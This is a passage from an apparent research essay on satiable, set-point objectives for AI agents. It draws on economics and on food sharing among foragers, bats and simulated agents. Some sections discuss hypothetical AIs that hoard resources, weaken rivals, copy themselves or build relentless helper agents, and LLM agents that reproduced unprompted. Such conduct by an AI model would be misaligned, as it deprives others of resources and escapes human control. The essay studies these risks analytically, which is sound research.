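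The agent needs much larger reserves if bad periods come in runs. If one bad period makes the next 90% likely, storing food for one more period cuts the risk of running out by only 10%, and the agent needs about 22 more periods' food to cut that risk by 90%. It needs even more if a rival might cut off its supply permanently, and it may then look for ways to control the supply or weaken the rival.

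*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this argument to extreme cases. It argues that an AI that is never certain it has reached its goal, or that wants to defend something until the end of time, would prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on more certainty or better defences. Even an AI that people did not threaten directly might worry that they would build a rival to it. The argument is convincing for a very powerful agent with a very long horizon and almost no costs, but the arithmetic above suggests that an agent with ordinary costs and a well-understood supply would keep a modest store.

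A penalty for excess does not prevent hoarding if it applies only to the food in the agent's body. A designer could also set a target for stored food, though Pihlakas counts such reserves among the goals that may have no limit. He adds that reducing short-term risk too much can make a system more fragile in the long term, which would give a prudent agent some reason to stop adding to its reserves.

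A single open-ended want, such as the one for gold coins in Pihlakas's environments, keeps an agent acquiring after its needs are met. Meeting those needs can even strengthen the want. Redwood Research gives the simplified case of an AI with motives that are 90% satisfiable with few resources and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once developers have satisfied the first part, almost all of the AI's remaining motivation comes from the second, although it would still want to avoid losing what they give it.

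### More agents

A set point limits how much one agent wants, but total demand still grows with the number of agents. Ten doublings turn one agent with a set point of 10 units into 1,024 agents that together need 10,240 units, although each still wants only 10.

Software is easy to copy, so this could happen quickly. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, food was plentiful and agents could use 150 units of energy to create offspring. The agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers tested only GPT-4o mini because running so many agents on other models would have cost too much. When they later brought back attacks and sharing, they allowed reproduction only while there were fewer than 60 agents.

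A set point for food gives an agent no reason to copy itself, unless the copies help it get food more reliably. But others may have a reason to copy it, such as a company that profits from satiable agents and will run as many as it has work for. Even if only one agent in a thousand copies itself once each period, and its copies do the same, the copiers will outnumber the rest after ten periods.

Agents may compete for ordinary resources. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) mentions charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority. A full battery needs no more charge, but if a thousand cars arrive at ten chargers, most of them have to wait. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of overload from a monopoly, in which a few agents capture most of a resource. In an overload, many agents make individually reasonable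 requests that add up to more than the system can supply. The agents in the paper's formal model always want more, but the total can also exceed the limit when each agent wants a fixed amount.

One reader who welcomed the proposal in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* had the same reservation, and thought it a great way to design agents of roughly human intelligence and speed, provided they did not spawn large numbers of clones. A designer could set a target for the combined consumption of an agent and all its copies, so that each new copy reduced the share of the others. That would remove much of the benefit of copying, but the designer would need a reliable way to tell which agents are copies of which.

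### Two targets for one room

If one agent is set to keep a room at 18°C and another to keep it at 22°C, the two can use far more fuel than either would need alone. William Powers, the engineer who developed perceptual control theory, explained conflict as two control systems trying to keep one variable at different values. The sociologist Kent McClelland later simulated such conflicts. The variable tends to settle between the two targets, with both systems working hard to hold it there.

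Suppose the room would be at 20°C if nobody did anything. The agent that wants 22°C can heat it, and the other can cool it. A unit of heating raises the temperature by one degree and a unit of cooling lowers it by one. Each agent has a squared penalty for being away from its target, and it also pays c·h² for h units of effort. The heating agent does best when

h = (22 − T)/c

where T is the temperature. The cooling agent's effort is (T − 18)/c. The two cancel at 20°C, with each agent using 2/c units of effort and paying 4/c for it.

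If c is 1, each agent uses 2 units of effort and incurs an effort penalty of 4. If c falls to 0.1, each uses 20 units and incurs a penalty of 40, and the room is still at 20°C. Both would be better off if they switched everything off. A set-point agent normally stops at its target however small c becomes, but here neither agent can reach its target, and lowering c makes both use more effort. The agent with the more powerful equipment can also move the temperature towards its own target, so both have a reason to acquire more power.

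Giving each agent a range of acceptable temperatures can prevent the conflict. If one accepts anything from 18°C to 21°C and the other anything from 20°C to 23°C, both are satisfied at 20°C and neither uses any fuel. Separate rooms would also work. If the ranges do not overlap and the agents cannot separate, they need to agree on a temperature or let someone else choose it.

### Wants that depend on what others have

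Some agents' targets move because other agents are trying to reach their own. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs that they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought economic growth could satisfy the first kind but that the second might be insatiable. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch developed the related idea of positional goods, such as a top job or a secluded house, whose value depends on other people not having them. If everyone gets richer, they can bid more for these goods, but they cannot all have them.

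An objective of this kind can look perfectly homeostatic. Suppose each of two agents wants 10 units plus a fraction a of what the other has, and dislikes having more or less than that. If they both reach their targets, each has

x = 10/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, each agent is satisfied with 20 units. With a = 0.8, each needs 50, and together they use up a stock of 100. With a = 1, each wants 10 more than the other, so they can never both be satisfied and keep taking until the stock runs out. Each agent's target is finite at any moment, but it rises every time the other agent reaches its own target.

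A designer can give agents fixed targets for food or energy, but for some goals, the amount an agent needs depends on other agents. An agent that has to win auctions needs to outbid its rivals, and an agent that has to protect itself needs defences that match whatever could attack it. Two cautious agents could each build up defences in response to the other, even if neither wanted anything the other had.

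### Building a helper that doesn't stop

The reader who imagined a lazy AI copying itself to fortify a bin of paperclips was reviving an argument that Stuart Armstrong made in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it values each paperclip equally and its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer would achieve at least as much expected utility, so if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself as one, that may be the easiest way to reach its target.

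A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximizer. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and tosses a coin. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. It knows that it would accept the 9, so it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its target. If it became a maximizer before the toss, it would turn down the 9 to get 10, which would raise its expected average to 9.

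Another commenter replied that the result comes from how Armstrong defines the satisficer. Its utility never stops rising, and it is content only in the sense that it has a rule for when to stop looking. An agent whose utility falls when there are too many paperclips would not want to become a paperclip maximizer or build one. This is a good defence of homeostatic objectives, since an agent with a set point of 10 would score −980,100 if its helper made 1,000 paperclips.

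Even with a penalty for excess, an agent could still use a helper that works relentlessly to keep the number of paperclips at exactly 10. But if that number has a variance of 0.01, even a perfect helper can improve the expected score by only 0.01. The agent should reject any helper whose drawbacks outweigh that gain, so the objection depends on helpers having almost no drawbacks.

Pihlakas held the agent answerable for its helper and also argued that a properly built helper would get diminishing returns from building walls, so it would stop and do something else. The worry, however, is that the agent would build a helper without the right objectives.

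His more useful point was that whoever ordered the 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the agent has no reason to keep 100 in the bin forever. If its objective is to deliver the order, it has nothing left to guard once the customer has the paperclips. Designers could give many tasks an end in this way, but not the task of maintaining an agent's energy supply, which continues for as long as the agent runs.

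*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. An AI that doesn't especially dislike work might still find it about as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job itself. Developers could penalise an AI in training for doing too much, but the supplement predicts that this would be a superficial fix that fails as the AI becomes more capable and changes itself, because pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it a little and never building anything that pushes harder. It also expects companies to avoid such training because persistent agents are more profitable. The supplement reports no experiment testing its prediction. If it is right, a designer would have to make the agent care whether everything it builds is also limited, and ensure that this concern survives further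 training.

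## Leaving, yielding and giving as three kinds of sharing

An agent that has eaten its fill on a food tile can let its neighbour eat in three ways. It can leave the tile because it has no more use for the food. It can stay until the neighbour pushes in, then yield because a struggle isn't worth the effort. Or it can carry food to a neighbour that cannot reach the tile. People often call all three sharing, and counting only the neighbour's meals would not distinguish them.

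Leaving means not taking a resource, yielding means letting another agent take it, and giving means spending effort or goods to hand it over. Satiation is enough to explain leaving. It explains yielding only when another agent can penalize the sated agent for keeping the resource. It does not explain giving, because being sated gives an agent no reason to work for others.

An experimenter can tell these behaviours apart by changing the neighbour. A full agent leaves the next unit whether its neighbour is starving, well fed or absent. An agent that yields should hold on to food longer when its neighbour is too weak to cause trouble. An agent that gives should respond to its neighbour's hunger, or to whether that neighbour has given food in return before. Pihlakas's benchmark scores cooperation separately, which makes sense because an agent can leave plenty of food without responding to its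 neighbour.

Biologists often don't count leaving as sharing. One definition of food sharing, given in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, is the transfer of a defendable item of food from one food-motivated individual to another. A full agent that walks away doesn't meet this definition, because it is not motivated by food and transfers nothing. Moore (1984), in *The evolution of reciprocal sharing*, uses a looser definition, under which an owner may share without losing anything, although helping always involves some loss to the helper. He mentions chimpanzees that abandoned their kills when they had apparently had enough. He also points out that others can force an owner to share but can rarely force anyone to help.

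### Tolerated theft

Nicholas Blurton Jones (1984), in *A selfish origin for human food sharing*, explained yielding by self-interest and called it tolerated theft. A hunter who has killed a large animal benefits less from each further portion, while a hungry latecomer would benefit a lot from the first. If guarding the surplus would leave the hunter worse off than losing it, he does better to let the latecomer have it.

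In *Food-Sharing Models*, Jaeggi and Gurven (2018) explain the idea with the Hawk–Dove game, in which each side is either willing to fight (Hawk) or backs down (Dove). If the two are equally strong but one values the food more, that one should play Hawk and the other Dove. In their example, a forager owns a whole collared peccary, a pig-like animal. The owner loses 102 kilocalories of subjective value by giving away a kilogram, while someone with no meat gains 6,172 by receiving it. The person without meat therefore has about 60 times as much reason to fight for that kilogram.

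On the peccary curve, the owner always loses a little by yielding. A satiable agent that has reached its set point loses nothing, so it should yield more easily. For example, if two agents each have a set point of 10 and the neighbour has eaten 4 units, the neighbour is still 6 units short.

| Units the holder has eaten | Value of one more unit to the holder | Value of that unit to the neighbour |
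|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | −1 | 11 |

A holder that has eaten 7 units should yield the next one if keeping it would mean losing more than 5 points. A holder that has eaten 9 should yield if it would mean losing more than 1 point, and a full holder should yield if it would mean losing any. The neighbour would accept a loss of up to 11 points to get the unit, so a full holder can expect a determined challenge for a unit it cannot use.

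The explanation fails when both agents are hungry. If both have eaten 4 units, the next is worth 11 points to each, and neither has more reason than the other to back down. Each could lose 6 points in the contest and still hope to come out ahead, but together they would lose 12, more than the unit is worth. Jaeggi and Gurven likewise expect harassment and then open conflict as the resource becomes nearly as valuable to the owner as to the latecomer.

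Yielding also depends on the neighbour's strength. If a hungry neighbour cannot make trouble for the holder, a holder that has eaten 7 units will eat the next three. A full holder that can lock up its surplus without effort has no reason to open the store, however hungry the neighbour is. In the chimpanzee groups that Moore discusses, dominant males received portions of a kill more often than lower-ranking ones, and he suggests that owners often decide whether to share based on the reaction they expect. Tolerated theft therefore gives little to hungry agents that are too weak to make trouble.

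*A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996) finds that tolerated theft is most likely with packets of intermediate size and in small groups, and that the resulting division is more likely to be unequal than equal. Moore similarly argues that nobody gains from sharing when everyone has plenty, and that the owner loses too much by sharing when food is desperately short.

A hunter has a surplus because a peccary is a single large unit of food. A set-point agent that gathers food one unit at a time stops at ten and never has a surplus to yield. It would mostly leave food, and would yield only when the resource came in large units, when it was occupying a place such as the tile, or when it had stored a reserve. A reserve makes yielding harder, though, because a unit the agent may need later has value to it now.

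### Why foragers share food

Anthropologists disagree about how much of the food sharing among hunter-gatherers is tolerated theft. The main alternative explanation is reciprocity, in which someone gives food now because the recipient is likely to return the favour. Reciprocity also protects both of them against a run of bad luck in hunting.

The theories make different predictions about who gets the meat. If sharing is tolerated theft, only need and power should matter. If it is reciprocity, hunters must have some control over where the meat goes, and they should favour people who have fed them. These predictions are hard to test because the person in need is often also a relative who has done the hunter favours in the past.

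Moore argued that sharing had a selfish origin. He quotes the anthropologist James Woodburn, who wrote that a Hadza hunter in Tanzania who failed to share a large animal with his camp would invite "violent retribution". In *To give and to give not*, Gurven (2004) accepts that there is strong evidence of tolerated theft in how the Meriam, an island people in the Torres Strait, share sea turtles. But he warns that the same people may share yams, bananas and chickens for other reasons.

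After comparing studies of many societies, Gurven concluded that many observations contradict tolerated theft and that some form of reciprocity may be the major part of food sharing, though he thought the evidence could not entirely rule out either explanation. Jaeggi and Gurven describe a later analysis of 25 studies of human foragers and other primates, which found that tolerated theft, kinship and reciprocity each had an independent effect of similar size. Tolerated theft correctly predicts that people share large items most, but it wrongly predicts that past favours and family ties make no difference.

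This weakens the comparison between satiable agents and human foragers. Set points reproduce the conditions for tolerated theft, because they make a surplus worthless to its holder, but they do not reproduce reciprocity, which requires agents to meet again, recognise one another and remember who gave what.

Set points do make reciprocity worthwhile at lower odds of return, though. In the peccary example, giving away a kilogram is worthwhile if the owner has at least a 1.7% chance of getting a kilogram back when he has no meat. A full agent with a spare unit loses only the effort of handing it over. If that effort counts as a loss of 0.5 and the agent expects to have eaten only 4 units when the neighbour returns the favour, a 5% chance of return is enough. An agent that could already keep track of favours would therefore have more reason to give if it were satiable than if it valued every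 unit equally.

### Bats and rats that feed one another

Vampire bats go beyond tolerating scroungers by regurgitating part of their blood meals for bats that have not fed. *Dynamic Duos?* describes this as a large sacrifice, since the donor spent time and energy getting the meal. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, write that females often feed both kin and non-kin that failed to find a meal, and that these relationships form as the bats roost together and groom one another.

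In early field studies, the biologist Gerald Wilkinson and others found that the help a bat gave was correlated with the help it received. A correlation in the wild could have many causes, so Gerald Carter and Wilkinson turned to captive bats. According to *Reciprocity*, they took one bat out of its colony, kept it without food for a day, returned it and recorded every donation it received. This let them choose which bat was hungry. The review counts the results as support for reciprocity.

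Norway rats also give according to need. *The smell of hunger* reports that they help a partner more readily the hungrier it is, apparently judging its hunger by smell. The researchers think a rat probably cannot fake this smell, so a donor can rely on it. An artificial agent that gave food to any neighbour reporting hunger would need a similar safeguard, because a full neighbour could gain by lying.

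Researchers still dispute whether any of this is reciprocity in the strict sense. *Game theory in biology* cites a review of animal societies that found little firm evidence of reciprocity and gave more weight to alternatives such as mutual benefit and coercion. Bats might feed their companions because they benefit from having them alive, whether or not those companions ever repay the meal. On either account, the donor's fullness does not explain the gift, because a full bat could simply digest its meal.

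### Agents that learned to trade

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a single simulation that produced behaviour resembling leaving, yielding and giving. Four agents lived on a grid with patches of fruit on one side and greens on the other. At each step, an agent ate 0.1 units of whatever food it carried, earning 0.1 points if it ate one kind and 1 point if it ate both. It also earned a point for each newly grown unit it collected, but none for picking up food that another agent had put down.

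Days and nights lasted 24 steps each. An agent could lose up to 10 points per step in the dark, so it had good reason to spend the night beside a campfire in the middle of the grid. A trip to one patch took up most of the day, so most agents reached the fire with only one kind of food and faced a long wait beside neighbours carrying the other kind.

The reward had no set point, and the agents lost nothing by carrying too much. But they ate at a limited rate, using up 4.8 units in a full day and night. When the researchers put six units in some patches, an agent could therefore collect more from one than it would eat before the next morning. Agents with such a surplus sometimes dropped part of it without getting anything in return. This was close to leaving, since they earned the same reward whether they dropped the food or kept it.

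With five units in every patch, the agents at first kept what they gathered. After about 55,000 rounds of training, they learned to trade. In four of the five trials they formed pairs, and each agent put down half a unit, walked to the other's place and picked up what the other had left. An agent gained about 4.5 points from a fair swap, and lost 0.5 points if another agent took its half unit and left nothing in return.

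Garbus and Pollack tested whether the agents would give without getting anything back by taking control of one agent in a pair and trying to cheat its partner. The partner took back its offer every time. The agents were less careful with outsiders, and the researchers stole at least one item from seven of the eight pairs.

Trade depended on the campfire. With a milder night penalty, agents stayed out to gather both foods for themselves and traded less. With no penalty, they still dropped some surplus food but almost never swapped, even after ten days of training. Trade seems to have required long periods in which the same agents were close together with nothing more rewarding to do.

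The fifth trial produced something like tolerated theft. One agent, Pink, had a patch of greens to itself, while two others, Blue and Orange, shared a patch of fruit. Pink dropped some greens on the ground and traded with Blue while Orange went to collect them. When the researchers took control of Pink and withheld the greens, Orange moved into the space Pink and Blue needed for their swap and got into position to take Blue's fruit. Pink had learned to give up part of its surplus to avoid this interference.

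No agent in this simulation could fight, so Pink risked only a lost trade. The episode therefore supports the general logic of tolerated theft, that an agent yields when it would lose more by keeping food than the food is worth. It is weaker evidence for homeostatic objectives, because these agents yielded and traded without having them. They did so because a limit on how fast they could eat made some of their food nearly worthless to them.

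### Making a partner's hunger one's own

An agent may also give without expecting anything back if its partner's shortage counts as its own. Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, presented an early version of the work at a workshop, and the full paper came out in the proceedings of the 2025 Artificial Life conference. They add half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

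D = D own + 0.5 × D partner

The agent still earns its reward by lowering D, but it can now do so by feeding its partner.

The experiment had four conditions. In the "none" condition, an agent regulated only its own state. In the "cognitive" condition, it could also see its partner's internal state, but that state had no effect on its drive. In the "affective" condition, the two drives were coupled, but the agent could not see its partner's state. In the "full" condition, the drives were coupled and the agent could see its partner's state. Each condition had 20 training runs.

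The simplest of the three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. An agent called the Possessor has food at every step and either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which can only receive it. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step unless the agent eats, and the episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row. An unfed Partner that starts High lasts about 20 steps on average.

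In this environment, a Possessor that cares only about itself should always eat, because passing the food carries a 10% chance that its energy will drop and eating carries no such risk. The Possessor also cannot overeat, since eating at High energy leaves it at High. It is never satiated, so the test cannot show what a satiated agent would do.

The results matched this analysis. Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Possessors with coupling kept both agents alive for long periods. In the affective condition they passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. In the full condition they passed it more selectively, when the Partner was Low.

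An environment of five squares in a line tests satiation better. The Partner cannot leave the left end, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor must pick up a portion, then either eat it or carry it to the Partner. The drive is squared, so overeating also counts against the agent, and energy falls at the same rate whether or not the agent moves.

A full delivery takes only about ten steps, including the walk back, while a portion lasts about 33. The Possessor could therefore eat, feed its Partner and still have time to spare before its next meal. Agents that regulated only themselves still didn't learn to give, even when they could see that the Partner was starving, because once sated they had no reason to make the trip.

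Coupling provides the reason. Suppose the Possessor is holding a portion, and its energy is 0.2 below the set point while the Partner's is 0.5 below. Eating would lower the combined drive by 0.03. Passing would lower the Partner's drive by 0.09, and half of that is 0.045, so the Possessor does better to pass. In general, if the Possessor is short by a and the Partner by b, passing the portion lowers the combined drive more than eating it when

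b > 2a − 0.05

The Possessor feeds itself first unless the Partner is roughly twice as hungry. Once the Partner is within 0.05 of its set point, another portion would make things worse, so a coupled agent that can see its Partner has a reason to stop feeding it.

In the third environment, both agents move around an open field and can feed each other. At every step, each agent has a small chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until its partner brings food. Without help, an immobile agent runs out of energy in about 300 steps. Here too, helping appeared only with coupling. In one run, a healthy agent fetched food and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

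### Reading another agent's state

So far the simulation had supplied the Partner's true internal state. Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for every agent. The Possessor learned a decoder that recovered its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to its Partner's expression.

The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived on the line of squares. Where there are two figures, one is for the version in which the Possessor saw the Partner's raw expression, and the other is for the version in which it saw the decoded energy.

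| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An agent that starts at its set point and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps. Partners in the cognitive condition survived for close to that long, so they probably received almost no food. Coupling increased survival at least sixfold when the decoder worked. The advantage of the full condition over the affective one is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

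An untrained decoder distorts the Possessor's perception of its Partner's hunger, yet coupling still helped. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and suggest it may be related to energy being continuous here. The decoder test also assumes honest partners. A full Partner cannot pretend to be starving, because an agent's expression follows automatically from its energy, much like the rats' smell.

### How much the coupling result shows

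Adding half of the partner's drive to an agent's objective directly rewards the agent for improving its partner's welfare, so it isn't surprising that these agents fed their partners. The results for agents without this coupling are more informative, because they show that limited needs, spare time and accurate information about a starving neighbour were together not enough to make agents give.

The environments with a passive Partner also ruled out reciprocity, because a Partner that cannot act cannot give food in return. In the open field both agents could have returned a favour, but uncoupled agents didn't learn to. This may be because accidents were rare and the learning algorithm discounted the future enough that a rescue hundreds of steps away counted for little. Coupling is not the only way to get agents to give, since Garbus and Pollack's agents gave food without it when their partners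 could return the favour immediately.

An episode ended when the Partner failed, but with a reward for reducing a drive, this gives a selfish Possessor very little reason to keep the Partner alive. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent's present drive limits the reward it can earn in future, so an agent already near its set point would lose almost no future reward if the episode stopped.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, a 2026 follow-up, removes the problem by letting the actor continue after its partner dies. It replaces trained networks with a small hand-built controller whose steps can all be inspected and whose parts can be disabled one at a time. In the simplest task, the actor has 0.55 units of energy and one item of food, while its partner has 0.20 units of energy. Seeing the partner's energy did not change the actor's behavior. With coupling, the actor switched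 from eating the food to passing it once the weight on its partner's distress exceeded about 0.91.

Giving left the actor with less for itself. An uncoupled actor ended with 0.79 units and its partner with 0.19, while a coupled actor ended with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. In a longer task, a coupled actor fetched food from one end of a corridor and delivered it at the other. It stopped helping when the author switched off the coupling or fed it a false signal of the partner's energy. As the paper acknowledges, the partner's state cannot affect an uncoupled controller's choice, so the result confirms how the mechanism works but doesn't show that observing a partner's state could never be enough to make a richer agent help.

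The actor also stopped helping when moving and staying alive used more energy. When they used little, it helped at every tested weight of 0.25 or more on its partner's distress. At medium and high energy use it never helped, even when its partner's distress counted as much as its own. The corridor has only one partner and one feeding place, so the exact limits mean little in other settings, but they show that even a strongly coupled agent may fail to help if conditions are hard enough.

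Coupling also changes how much an agent takes. An agent with a set point of 10, coupled to a partner that also needs 10 and cannot gather food, has reason to take up to 20 units from a shared stock. With five such partners, it has reason to take up to 60. The agent is still satiable if its partners' needs are finite, but it leaves less behind. Another agent that needs the same stock gains nothing unless the coupling includes its hunger too.

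## Diminishing marginal utility and what it implies about sharing

A coupled agent feeds its neighbour because a designer has made the neighbour's hunger part of its objective. Diminishing marginal utility, an idea from economics, is a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on such a design. Each further unit of a good usually adds less than the one before, so a unit tends to do more for someone who has little than for someone who has plenty. Pihlakas applies this idea to goals that have no natural limit. It is a good argument that agents can gain from sharing, but a much weaker argument that selfish agents will share.

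### From ducats to tea

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, wanted to explain why sensible people turn down bets that pay well on average. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), he imagined a poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man could reasonably sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He explained this by saying that an extra ducat means ten times as much to someone with 100 ducats as to someone with 1,000. The value of x ducats is then u = ln x, apart from the choice of scale.

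Bernoulli also used the curve to show the benefit of spreading risks. A merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. On average, 7,200 ducats' worth of goods arrives whether he uses one ship or two. But if he sends the goods in one ship, they are worth as much to him as 6,751 ducats for certain, and if he divides them equally between two ships, they are worth 7,033.

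Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a former Prussian official, published two rules about consumption in 1854. The first is that each additional unit of a good brings a person less pleasure than the one before, until the person is satiated. The second is that people with limited means do best when the last unit they spend on each good brings the same pleasure. According to Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, economists forgot Gossen's work, and William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras redid part of it from 1871.

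In a book first published in 1890, Marshall defined the marginal utility of a thing as the utility of the part that a person only just thinks worth buying. He wrote that marginal utility falls with every increase in the amount the person already has, and called this the "law of satiable wants or of diminishing utility", as if the two were the same. In his example, someone might pay 10 shillings for one pound of tea a year rather than go without. They buy 10 pounds a year at 2 shillings a pound, and might not want more than 30 pounds a year if tea were free.

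Marshall's tea drinker wants no more than 30 pounds of tea a year and leaves the rest, whereas Bernoulli's utility curve for ducats never stops rising. Marshall also limited the law of diminishing marginal utility to people whose tastes stay the same. He accepted that avarice and ambition are often insatiable, because indulging them can make them stronger.

### Gold, silver and shoes

Pihlakas uses set points for final goals and diminishing returns for open-ended instrumental goals, to stop an agent from accumulating only whatever is easiest to get. One of his environments has silver coins as well as food, drink and gold, and the agent should not neglect either gold or silver.

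Economists describe such preferences with indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations that an agent values equally. Suppose the agent's value for coins is ln(1 + gold) + ln(1 + silver). Five coins of each metal are then worth the same as 8 gold and 3 silver, 11 gold and 2 silver, 17 gold and 1 silver, or 35 gold and no silver. The agent needs 6 more gold coins to make up for going from two silver coins to one, and another 18 to make up for losing the last one. Economists call a curve with this shape convex.

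If the agent only counted coins, one gold coin would always make up for one silver coin, and the metals would be perfect substitutes. Perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, are the opposite extreme. Someone with one left shoe gets almost nothing from a second right shoe. Pihlakas mentions complements as a possible kind of objective but has not built an environment with them.

The agents he tested did badly here too. With changing layouts, the trained agents averaged between −183.42 and −173.47, close to the random agent's −176.47, while the handwritten rules averaged 16.82. GPT-4o mini scored −167.60 in its only trial. Since the scores include heavy penalties for hunger and thirst, they are a poor measure of how well any of the agents balanced the two metals.

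Even perfect balancing would only affect how an agent divides its effort among its own goals. For example, an agent that wants gold and silver equally can still take all of both.

### How agents gain by trading and pooling

Agents with convex indifference curves have a reason to trade. Suppose A has 17 gold coins and 1 silver coin, and B has 1 gold coin and 17 silver coins. If A swaps eight gold coins for eight of B's silver coins, each agent has nine of both, and the value of each agent's coins rises from 3.58 to 4.61. Both gain, even if neither cares about the other. Agents that care only about their total number of coins have no reason to trade, because each has 18 before and after the swap.

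When there is only one good, agents have nothing to swap, but transferring some of it can still raise their total utility. Suppose A has 9 units of food, B has 1, and both value food at u = ln x. Moving one unit from A to B lowers A's utility by 0.118 and raises B's by 0.693, almost six times as much. Dividing the food equally raises the sum of their utilities from 2.20 to 3.22. If both agents had the same linear utility function instead, transfers would not change the sum.

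Selfish agents have the strongest reason to share when neither knows who will be lucky. Suppose that in each round one agent, chosen with even odds, finds 9 units of food and the other finds 1, and that the food spoils before the next round. An agent on its own expects a utility of half of ln 9, or 1.10, the same as it would get from 3 units for certain. If the agents promise to split whatever they find equally, each gets 5 units every round and a utility of 1.61, so both expect to gain when they make the promise.

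Keeping the promise is harder, because the lucky agent always does better in that round by keeping its 9 units.

| Both agents' objective | Expected value alone | Value with the promise | Lucky agent's gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Logarithmic | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| Set point of 10 | −41 | −25 | 24 |

If breaking the promise ends the arrangement permanently, an agent has to compare what it gains now with what it loses in later rounds. A logarithmic agent keeps the promise if it values the next round at least 54% as much as the present one. For an agent with a set point of 10, the threshold is 60%. A linear agent never keeps the promise, because the arrangement is worth nothing to it.

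A lower set point can make the promise unnecessary. If both agents have a set point of 5 units, the lucky one takes 5 and leaves 4, and the other can bring its total up to 5. This requires no memory, trust or future rounds, as long as the unlucky agent can reach the leftover units.

The benefit of pooling also depends on the agents having different luck. If each agent's luck is independent of the other's, they are both lucky a quarter of the time and both unlucky a quarter of the time. The promise then raises expected utility only to 1.35. If they always find the same amount, the promise doesn't raise expected utility at all.

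### Pooling stocks that grow

Linear agents look less rational when what they own grows in proportion to its size. In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, Peters and Adamou (2015) model organisms whose mass changes by a random percentage each period. Suppose good and bad periods are equally likely, and a stock grows by 60% in a good one and shrinks by 40% in a bad one. It grows by 10% per period on average, but one good period and one bad one together multiply it by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. Over many periods, a typical stock shrinks by about 2% per period, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average.

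If two agents with independent luck pool their stocks after each period and divide them equally, their stocks grow by about 3.8% per period in the long run. In Peters and Adamou's model, where growth happens continuously, the long-run growth rate is

μ − σ²/(2N)

where μ is the average growth rate, σ measures the size of the random fluctuations, and N is the number of agents that pool. An agent on its own has N = 1, so it loses the most to fluctuations. Pooling can even benefit the faster grower of a pair. If σ is 0.4 for both, it gains as long as its average growth rate is less than 8 percentage points above its partner's.

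The expected size of the stock is the same with or without pooling, so a linear agent still has no reason to join. After a good period, it could raise its expected stock by leaving. But groups that pool would outgrow agents that don't, so evolution could favour pooling even if no individual chose it. Peters and Adamou suppose that a mutation hard-wires sharing with no direct disadvantage.

They also assume that nothing limits growth, and acknowledge that the model describes resource limits poorly. It would not fit a fishing ground, for example. In this model, agents cooperate so that they can all have more, which leaves less for anyone outside the group.

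### Generosity that costs little

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues more generally that diminishing returns make cooperation easier. Someone who would get little or nothing from using a resource loses little by giving it away or trading it. In one example, two of four equally capable foragers share. When one sharer has a lucky day, she feeds the other, who would otherwise die, and he feeds her when she is unlucky. The two who don't share each die the first time they are unlucky. Such runs of bad luck are realistic, since Hadza hunters of large game succeeded on average once in 37 hunting days in the wet season.

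Vallstrom also simulated agents that divide a gain in one round and then get partners for a second according to how generous they are. Generosity spreads in these simulations because it gets agents better partners. With diminishing returns, proposers do about equally well in the first round whether they offer a little or almost half, so they lose little by offering more to get a better partner later. Their offers are therefore larger than they would be with linear returns.

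The evidence from people is less clear. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Vallstrom reports that responders reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, and counts this as a sign of cooperation. But someone who only wanted money would also be reluctant to reject a small share of a large sum. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer, people give away a smaller share of larger sums. If diminishing returns within the game made people generous, they should give away a larger share. One of the studies cited does support the argument, finding that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did.

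### What a selfish agent would do with its ninth unit

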